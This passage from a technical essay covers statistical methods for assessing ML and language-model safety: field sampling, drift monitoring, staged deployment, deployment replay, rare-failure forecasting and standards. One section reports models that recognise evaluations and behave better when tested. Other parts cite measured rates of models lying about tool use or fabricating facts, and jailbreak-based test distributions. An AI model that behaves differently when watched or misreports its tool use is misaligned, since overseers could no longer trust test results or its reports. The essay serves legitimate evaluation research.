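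For pictures without classes, the assessor could put an upper limit on the MMD instead. This limits how much the average of any quantity that varies smoothly with the features can change. But failures often start abruptly and occur in a small region, so the failure probability may change a lot even when the MMD is very small.

### Conditions nobody has seen

A condition that makes up 0.1% of use is absent from $n$ random field samples with probability $0.999^n$. This falls to 5% at $n=2{,}995$. By the same calculation, 2,995 tests without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. If there are fifty such conditions, it takes about 6,900 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing them all.

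Conditions that are individually too rare to appear may together be fairly common. Their total probability is the missing mass, and the usual estimate is one that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

$$\hat m=\frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ samples. To see why it works, take one scene out of the sample at random. The chance that no other scene is of the same kind is $N_1/n$, and the next scene to arrive has about the same chance of being new. If 10,000 field scenes include 30 kinds that appear only once, the missing mass is about 0.3%.

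Splitting the sample gives the upper limit on the missing mass that a safety claim needs. If an assessor lists every kind of scene found in the first 7,000, and nine of the other 3,000 scenes are of unlisted kinds, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the share of scenes in use that are of unlisted kinds is 0.52% at 95% confidence.

If the tests cover only the listed kinds, in the right proportions, this limit adds to the failure bound. Let $q$ be the bound for listed kinds and $m$ the limit on the rest. At worst, every unlisted kind causes a failure, so

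$$p\le q+m.$$

With $q=0.1\%$ and $m=0.52\%$, the bound is 0.62% at a confidence of at least 90%. The earlier example allowed 0.5% of inputs to be of new kinds. The assessor could support that allowance at 95% confidence if about 600 further field scenes were all of listed kinds.

An assessor who draws the tests directly from use should not add the missing mass. New kinds then have the same chance of appearing in the tests as in use, so the ordinary bound already includes them.

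The estimate depends on how finely the assessor divides scenes into kinds. If every scene counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. If "day" and "night" are the only kinds, it is almost certainly zero, even if the sample includes no fog. The kinds therefore have to distinguish the conditions that could make the network fail.

### Before launch

A new system has no field data, but it can sometimes run alongside an older one. Strigini and Littlewood describe this for an industrial plant. The new software receives the same live sensor readings as the existing control system, so its inputs are realistic, but it doesn't control anything. Engineers investigate every difference between the two systems' outputs as a possible fault, using the old system as an oracle.

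Tests from shadow running and old recordings stay realistic only while the old system is in control. For example, a car that brakes earlier than its predecessor will meet the next situation at a different speed and distance. The old system is also a poor oracle where the new one should behave differently. Rare demands provide few tests. If the conditions for an emergency shutdown have arisen ten times in a plant's history, shadow running and old recordings together offer only about ten realistic tests. Strigini and Littlewood would run them anyway, in case the artificial tests lack something essential.

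A new system can change how people work, so data from its predecessor may not reflect how the new one will be used. Prototype data can mislead too, because people avoid a clumsy function that they would rely on in the finished product. Old records can still show how often people need to do a task, even one they used to do by hand. For systems with expensive operators, Strigini and Littlewood suggest recording their training sessions in simulators, which produces fairly realistic input at little extra cost.

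A pilot fleet produces field data only for the places and users in the pilot, and operators tend to choose easy sites. The assessor should therefore treat the pilot data as a sample from the pilot's own profile, and use the re-weighting or extra tests described earlier for the wider launch.

### Repeated checks in operation

Once the system is in use, the assessor can repeat the comparisons, but each one is another chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but the assessor has to know the number of tests in advance.

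A running bet doesn't have this limitation. Suppose class 3 should make up 0.2% of demands, and the assessor wants to detect a rise to about 1%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 5 after each class 3 demand, because such a demand is five times as likely at the higher share, and by about 0.992 after any other demand. If the true share is still 0.2%, the stake stays at 1 on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts, by a standard result on fair games called Ville's inequality. If the share is 1%, the stake reaches 20 after somewhat over 400 demands on average.

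This bet detects only a rise in class 3, so the assessor has to divide the initial stake among several bets to watch for other changes. It also assumes that one class 3 demand doesn't make another more likely. Successive video frames violate this assumption, and counting each scene once only partly fixes the problem. Rabanser and colleagues left the detection of shifts in such correlated data to future work.

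When a system leaves its ODD, it needs to respond faster than a statistical comparison allows. Some limits, such as speed, location or the amount of rain on a sensor, are easy to check directly. For others, a detector can score each image by how unusual it is, for example by its distance from the training images in feature space. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* includes tools that assess each input as it arrives and tools that need a window of inputs.

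Suppose 0.1% of inputs are outside the ODD, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. Then only about 9% of its alarms are genuine. If the system stops safely at every alarm, the missed inputs add at most 0.005 percentage points to the failure probability, so the detector is worth having if users can tolerate the stops. But the 95% was measured only on departures that somebody thought to test. An image from outside the ODD can also look ordinary, for example if it shows a road where the system isn't allowed to drive.

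### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from the field are expensive and often late, so developers try to infer accuracy from the network's outputs. This can work well under label shift. The cats-and-dogs network classifies 85% of dogs and 5% of cats as dogs. If dogs make up a share $d$ of the pictures in use, the network classifies a share $0.85d+0.05(1-d)$ of them as dogs. Suppose it classifies 77% of an animal shelter's unlabelled pictures as dogs. Then $d$ is 90%, and the network's accuracy on those pictures is 86%.

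The calculation goes wrong if the shelter's dogs look different from those in the tests. Suppose dogs make up 90% of the shelter's pictures but the network recognises only 75% of them. It then answers "dog" for 68% of the pictures. The assessor would infer from this that 79% of the pictures show dogs and that the accuracy is 87%. Both figures look plausible, but the true accuracy is 77%.

Averaging the network's confidence over field pictures is even simpler, but it assumes that the network is right as often as its confidence implies. Networks can be confidently wrong, as Li and colleagues' experiment with swapped digit labels showed. Comparing the network's answers with those of a second network offers some protection. When the two disagree about a picture with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so their failure probabilities add up to at least the rate of disagreement. The sum can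 be higher because both networks can make the same mistake.

Without labels, no method can detect pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs does not change. These estimates are useful for deciding when to investigate, but they cannot replace a confidence bound.

To get a new bound, the assessor labels a random sample of recent field inputs. Because the sample comes from actual use, the assessor doesn't need to compare distributions, and 2,995 passes without a failure again support a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the period the sample came from, since inputs may be different next winter.

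Rabanser and colleagues suggest saving effort by labeling only the pictures that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the field. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures. Because the classifier selects these pictures for being unusual, their failure rate is a biased estimate of the overall rate.

If the developers repair the system, the next test sample must also be new. Strigini and Littlewood point out that repeating old tests gives no better assurance than running the same number of new ones. Repeating them is mainly useful for showing whether the repair changed only what the developers expected.

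### Staged deployment

Many operators start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much confidence this practice justifies. They make a claim about the chance of any mishap over a limited future period, which is much easier to support than a claim that the failure rate is very low.

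They use conservative Bayesian inference, starting from the assessor's probability $P_0$ that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose the system has operated for some time without one. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have survived this long. Over a further period $k$ times as long, it would survive with probability $x^k$, so the chance of a mishap in that period is

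$$\frac{(1-P_0)\,x\,(1-x^k)}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,x}.$$

The worst case is the value of $x$ that maximizes this quantity. For $k=5$ it is about 0.7, which describes a system that would probably have survived so far but would probably fail soon.

The table gives Bishop and colleagues' figures for 95% confidence in no mishaps. The middle column applies to a fleet of constant size, and the last to one that grows at a constant rate.

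| $P_0$ | Next period, constant fleet | Next period, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 times the past | 1.45 times |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With $P_0=0.92$, two months of safe operation by a constant fleet support the other ten months of a one-year pilot. A fleet growing linearly reaches the supported distance sooner. Its total distance rises with the square of time, so covering $k$ times the past distance takes $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times as long as the past operation did. A sudden expansion shortens the supported period further, from 7.2 years to 5.8 if a manufacturer doubles production after five years.

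The results are very sensitive to $P_0$. By the formula above, lowering it from 0.92 to 0.90 cuts the supported period for a constant fleet to about three times the length of past operation. At 0.95 or above, the assessor has enough confidence to support a period of any length, even before the system has operated at all. However, Bishop and colleagues recall that the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to destroy it, despite expensive development and verification.

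Bishop and colleagues consider a sizeable $P_0$ plausible for a simple safety monitor on a truck in a mine, but not for the control functions of cars on public roads, which tend to be complex and depend heavily on machine learning. For those functions, the assessor could start from a belief that the failure probability is tiny instead of zero, which supports a similar argument over short periods. A single mishap disproves the absence of faults and removes the confidence based on it. Bishop and colleagues think this response is right early on, when a safe car should have no serious accidents, but acknowledge that the method is inadequate once a fleet is so large that even safe cars will have some.

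The argument also requires the system and its use to stay the same from one stage to the next. Expansion usually brings new roads and new users, so the assessor needs the checks described above before each stage.

### What the logs leave out

Operational logs often record a failure but not its type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this missing detail can make an assessor overconfident even when the calculation uses a worst-case prior. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to intervene in an automated car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly, with probability $u$, or by missing a danger, with probability $v$.

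If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. After one failure in $n$ decisions, however, the probability of the log depends on whether it gives the type:

| What the log records | Probability of the log |
|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | $(u+v)(1-u-v)^{n-1}$ |
| One needless intervention | $u(1-u-v)^{n-1}$ |

Suppose a good monitor fails almost only by missing dangers, so $u$ is extremely small. A needless intervention is then strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed, but not how, cannot draw that conclusion.

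In their scenario, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in 10 billion decisions, and assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. The monitor makes about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions and then fails once. If the log records the type of failure, the assessor needs about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the original bound. Without the type, the calculated number is roughly a thousandth of that. If the assessor can set a lower limit on the total failure probability but not on the probability of each type, and the log records the type, the assessor cannot regain the lost confidence.

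Much of the gap comes from the extreme priors that the method allows, and evidence about how often similar monitors fail in each way would narrow it. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative. For existing logs that don't record the type of each failure, they propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

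Even a detailed log may not show whether an intervention was needless. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the simulation. The log therefore has to keep the sensor data from before each intervention, the software version and the driving conditions. Salako and Muhammad cite as a precedent an American field trial of connected vehicles, in which researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added details such as lighting, weather and road layout.

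## Sampling-based claims about language models

A language model accepts any text, and nobody has a short list of conditions for requests that range from tax questions to love poems. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible prompts at about $10^{10000}$ for a model that reads up to 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words. An engineer testing a railway camera, by contrast, can at least list the weather, light and track conditions it will meet, even if the list turns out to be incomplete.

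The profile also differs between products. A developer may sell the same model as a tutor and as a coding tool, each with its own users and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that grade other models' answers. Each certificate holds for one combination of answering model, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution, and changing any of these requires a labelled sample from the new distribution.

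Users adapt to the model. They reword requests it refuses, and if a new version is better at spreadsheets, they give it more spreadsheet work. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next input, so a new model changes its own inputs even if its users behave as before.

The verdict on an input is no longer fixed either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If $e(x)$ is the probability that a reply to prompt $x$ is a failure, then

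$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,e(x).$$

A prompt that passes once may still fail the hundredth time someone sends it.

### The population behind a benchmark score

Developers usually report benchmark scores, such as 80% on 200 questions, sometimes with an error bar. Such a score can estimate two quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards institute NIST. Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on those 200 questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all potential questions similar to them.

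Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and suppose it answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the average score has variance

$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}(\theta)+\frac{\mathbb E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term disappears for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. Suppose a model always gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is 80% plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, and asking the same questions again does not narrow that range.

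*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. The mixed models gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the questions.

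Neither method identifies the wider population. Benchmark developers write or collect questions, and seldom draw them at random from a list of everything people ask. "Questions similar to those in the benchmark" therefore means whatever population these questions would fairly represent, which may not resemble the questions any product's users ask. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models, so a model would probably score lower in a service for chemists than on the benchmark. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so an assessor would gain little by using those labels as demand classes.

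Princeton researchers who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs cite a growing number of field reports that describe a gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in deployment. An error bar for generalized accuracy does not reflect the gap. The researchers call their own findings preliminary.

### Declaring the distribution

An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by writing a program that generates prompts and limiting the claim to the distribution of prompts it produces. The program can supply any number of independent prompts, so the assessor knows how the sample arose and can apply the Clopper-Pearson bound.

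Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues used sampling to certify language models for bias. Each test is a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, all preceded by the same randomly drawn prefix. The prefix comes from one of three declared distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts designed to get around a model's safety training), or small changes to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model. A bias detector serves as the oracle. The certificate bounds the probability of an unbiased response to a whole set of prompts, rather than to a single prompt. Several of these prefix distributions easily defeated the safety training of leading models, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

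Later work covers other kinds of use. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, generate questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and add distracting text and synonyms. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify conversations formed by random paths through a graph that connects harmful questions with similar meanings. For the worst model, the lower bound on the failure probability reached 70%.

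*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions, partly so that non-engineers can inspect them. In one example, Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave unsafe responses to at least 90% of driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. In another, the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

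These are lower bounds on failure, and they carry over to real use much better than upper bounds do. Suppose a share $w$ of real requests follows the declared distribution, on which the failure probability lies between $L$ and $U$. Nothing is known about the rest, so

$$wL\;\le\;p\;\le\;wU+(1-w).$$

Results on a declared distribution are better evidence that a model has a problem than that a product is safe. If one request in 1,000 resembles the adversarial email prompts, the 24% leak rate on those prompts means that at least 0.024% of all requests lead to a leak. A perfect result on the same prompts would only show that at most 99.9% of all requests lead to a leak, because the other requests remain untested.

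Even the lower bound on risk depends on how the prompts are weighted. *BEAVER* (2025), a verification tool, draws 300 prompts per task by pairing a request with an instruction from a bank of jailbreak personas and texts, with all pairs equally likely. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task were risky, at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence level to 99% lowered the bounds by only one or two percentage points, but changing the bank could have a far larger effect. If 45 of 100 equally likely prompts are risky, adding 100 harmless ones cuts the rate to 22.5% without any change to the model, although a real attacker would keep using the prompts that work.

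Lumos lets the programmer give some prompts more weight than others, so an assessor with usage data could turn a declared distribution into an operational profile. Equal weights are a poor substitute for such data. PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph that Lumos cites, covers about 17,000 diseases, and a program that sampled them uniformly would generate prompts about an obscure syndrome as often as about diabetes.

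### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an existing product can sample its traffic instead. Three OpenAI researchers described these production evaluations in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed the idea further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They choose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of the new model's rate after release. The same grader then measures the actual rate once the model is released.

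The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The forecasts are based on replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
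| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Calculator hacking means using a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.)

Across three releases, the method predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the method. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, but they revised the forecasts after the release, before seeing the outcomes, and later corrected errors in the comparison figures. They therefore do not present the final advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmatory.

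An ordinary confidence bound would not have covered errors of this size. For instance, if the harassment forecast came from 200,000 replies, it would correspond to 73 cases, and the 95% upper bound would be about 44 per 100,000, below the actual rate of 63 per 100,000.

The method assumes that people will have the same conversations with the new model as with the old one. Williams and colleagues tested this by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. Changing the source of the conversations accounted for errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, which better engineering should reduce. A factor of 2.5 is encouraging for a forecast, but it would turn a bound of 0.1% into 0.25%. It also comes from similar models released months apart, and the researchers warn against expecting the same stability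 when a model gains major new abilities.

The sample also excludes a lot of traffic: business accounts, API access, the Codex coding product, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improvement. A bound from this sample doesn't apply to a service that a hospital builds on the same model.

Outsiders cannot access the logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. That is surprisingly accurate for old conversations with much weaker models, but the comparison covers only ChatGPT, and WildChat's users were also ChatGPT users.

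Replay can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour nobody was looking for. The team planned an audit of about 700,000 real replies and assumed it would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that makes up 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average and rarely fewer than ten. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic, but the only evidence that it can find one is a retrospective test that detected calculator hacking in an earlier model.

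Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. A million replies without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion requests.

### From a thousand queries to a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures before any occur. They assign each query $x$ an elicitation probability $e(x)$, the chance that it produces a failure, instead of a single pass or fail. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing one, and the model's word probabilities can reveal that chance.

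Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, roughly the worst to expect among $n$ queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions a transformed version of $Q$ eventually rises in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\approx \frac{\ln n-b}{|a|}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten:

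| Queries | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. If the second value were 1 in 20,000, the last row would be 1 in 38.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for four Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were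 too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out harmful answers worded differently.

A second quantity, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one reply. It can be high even if every query is individually low-risk. For example, a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each give a 63% chance of at least one failure. The team checked these forecasts up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same set of 100,000 queries. They argue that longer forecasts need only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has tested the method on actual deployments of millions or billions of queries.

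The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which in the main experiment consists of queries a single model writes when asked for harmful ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift and that real adversaries may adapt. Someone who finds the query in the table that succeeds one time in 60 can send it 200 times, with about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. That query was one in 100,000 in the test but makes up all of that person's use, so the density ratio between use and test is 100,000.

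Extrapolation can fail even if the distribution of queries doesn't shift. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in a language in which the safety training doesn't work at all. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, so the fitted line will usually not reflect them. A million queries would include about 20, and the safety training would fail on all of them. The earlier bounds on the failure probability would still hold, because they assume nothing about the shape of the tail, but for the same reason they can't be used to make forecasts as specific as those from extrapolation.

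### Models that can tell a test from real use

All three approaches assume that a model responds to a given kind of request the same way in testing and in use. This may be wrong if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. In an earlier account of training models not to scheme, OpenAI reported far fewer covert actions after the training but cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

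Whether an input looks like a test affects how likely the model is to fail, and test designers rarely match the frequency of this feature to real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves on inputs it classifies as tests and misbehaves on 1% of all others. It classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real requests as tests. The failure probability is then 0.01% in the test and 0.95% in use. The model would have a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, in which case the assessor would report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability. Giving the test prompts the same topics and wording as real requests would not help if some other cue still revealed the test.

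Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from evaluations or real use. It identified nearly all records from conventional evaluations, public and private, and mistook about one real conversation in twenty for an evaluation. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. By the rule for domain classifiers, this accuracy implies that the total variation distance between these evaluations and real traffic is above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

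A model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering a test or its overseers. In alignment tests, these signs were far more common than in real traffic, and a grader more often judged that they had affected the model's decisions. Written reasoning may not show everything, so these rates could be too low. They can also change during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reports that signs of awareness increased about tenfold between early and late versions of one model.

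Replayed conversations produced roughly the same rates as real traffic on all these measures, which strongly supports sampling real use. But, as with domain classifiers, a detector that uses different cues might still distinguish the two. For example, earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from the previous model and may differ in style from the new model's.

Replay is harder when the model uses tools, since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original session, the matching code, records of past tool calls and read-only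 access to network services.

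## What standards ask assessors to declare and check

An assessor can use any of the methods described so far and still publish only a failure rate. A standard can prevent this by listing what must be reported with it. The standard closest to this subject is ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is still a draft, dated December 2025, which BSI made available in the UK in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026). The ISO/IEC vote on the draft closed on 28 April, and the ISO/IEC catalogue still listed it at that stage in mid-2026, so the final text may differ.

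Part 2 of the series, from ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, which can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region. Its introduction distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, from proving it, which takes formal analysis. The draft of Part 3 likewise calls statistical approaches "not sound", meaning that they offer no guarantee. The draft doesn't require a confidence bound, which falls between demonstration and proof because one can prove how often the procedure behind it gives a wrong bound.

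### What the draft requires

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The draft requires an organisation, under "Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods", to define and document the intended domain of use, including its relevant attributes. The organisation must also state whether the assessment covers unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background chatter and poor microphones are inside the domain, and Austrian German is outside it.

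The organisation also has to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it. In a targeted test, such as adding typing errors to a text, the system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. In a comparison of normal and difficult conditions, it counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold.

The clause "Verification and validation" requires test sets that are complete and representative of the domain. Assessors must test each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. Test data should be "semantically" independent of the training data, which would presumably rule out testing on the next frame of a training video. An organisation may divide the results by region of the domain, but must justify the division to avoid skewing the evaluation. Under "Selection of datasets representative of a robustness dimension",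 the organisation must document and justify its choice of data, including the selection criteria and any tools that generated or altered the data.

The most useful requirement for detecting distribution shift is under "Operation and monitoring". The organisation must regularly collect data representative of actual use and test whether the network still meets the original thresholds on that data, more often if the risk is high. If the network keeps learning, the organisation must test it on both the old and the new data distributions. A later re-evaluation repeats the original validation and documents how the network and its domain have changed.

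### A changed mix of speakers

The draft treats a changed mix of users as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men. If the error rate were 4% for men and 10% for women, the overall error rate would be 7% for the intended mix and 5.2% for the actual one. It would be 8.8% if 80% of speakers were women.

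The draft classifies this example as out-of-distribution robustness, with the intended domain as the baseline. But the clause "In-domain robustness assessment" defines distribution-shift robustness as the ability to handle data distributed differently from the training data. The two baselines can conflict because, as with the network sold to an animal shelter, the training data can differ widely from use even when the test inputs match it.

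### What the draft leaves open

The draft sets no sample size or confidence level, and it doesn't require a confidence interval for the failure rate that the assessor compares with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the assessor runs 50 tests. A network that fails on 2% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing all 50, which would give it a measured failure rate of zero and count it as robust. After 50 passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 6%.

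Confidence intervals appear only in an example of bootstrap resampling, in which the developer retrains the network on many resampled versions of a dataset and measures how much performance varies. That interval shows how much the choice of training data affects performance. An assessor with one finished network instead needs an interval that shows how far the network's test result could be from its true failure probability.

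Sampling error also matters when the threshold applies to a drop in performance. Suppose a network is right on 95% of 1,000 clear scenes and 93% of 1,000 different foggy ones. The measured drop is two percentage points, but its 95% upper limit is about 3.7, so the result does not support a claim that the drop is below three points. The draft also allows pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition of interest, which can give a much more precise estimate. If the 1,000 foggy scenes are altered copies of the clear ones, and the network gets 25 scenes right only in the clear version and five only in the foggy version, the measured drop is still two points but the upper limit is 2.9.

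A network can be unreliable even if its accuracy drops only slightly when conditions change. One that is right 70% of the time in clear weather and 69% in fog would meet a two-point limit on the drop. One that is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 96% in fog would fail, although it makes far fewer mistakes in fog than the first.

The draft mentions an "expected distribution" only as one of several attributes a developer can use to describe data, along with ranges, categories and formats, so stating frequencies is optional. An organisation could describe the domain of Wiesbrock's pet classifier as cats and dogs without giving their proportions. With a threshold of 10%, the network would then pass with Tester 1's pictures and fail with Tester 2's, and each tester could document a reason for choosing those pictures.

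The draft requires test sets to be representative but gives no procedure for showing that they are. It also uses "representative" both for datasets that reflect the intended domain and for datasets that reflect a "robustness dimension" such as fog. A set made up entirely of foggy scenes can be ideal for measuring the failure rate in fog, but the assessor also needs to know how often fog occurs to calculate how much those failures matter in use.

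Even the requirement to set thresholds in advance has a gap. If an organisation sets no threshold at the start of a project, the draft lets it choose one during development, after a baseline evaluation of performance. A developer could therefore see roughly how well the network performs and then pick a threshold it will meet. The later assessment would still comply, because the threshold was set before the assessment.

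### Other standards and the AI Act

IEC 61508 goes much further on statistics, although it was written with conventional software in mind. Its failure-free bound requires, among other conditions, that the test distribution match operational demands. An annex lists the number of tests needed at 95% and 99% confidence, but the standard attaches no confidence to its reliability levels, as Bishop and colleagues complained.

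Newer documents on machine learning rely more on argument. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, requires developers to specify their datasets and explain why the evidence supports the safety claim. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets no numerical pass mark but requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence. It also requires developers to define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

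The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about frequencies. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it calls a dataset representative when the dataset's key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in the intended application. EASA also asks for quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data. These bounds normally assume that the new inputs and the training data come from the same distribution, so they depend on the dataset being representative.

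The EU AI Act leaves most technical detail to standards. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have "appropriate statistical properties". The data must also reflect the geographical and other settings of intended use, so if a pet classifier sold in Germany were high-risk, its data would presumably need to reflect the mix of pets there. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a sample size or a confidence level, but Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand.

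| Document | Domain | Frequencies | Representative data | Confidence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft | Documented domain of use | Optional | Required, without a procedure | Not required | Regular re-testing on data from use |
| IEC 61508 | Demands on the safety function | Tests must match demands | A condition of the statistical bound | Test numbers for 95% and 99% | Compare demand and failure rates with design assumptions |
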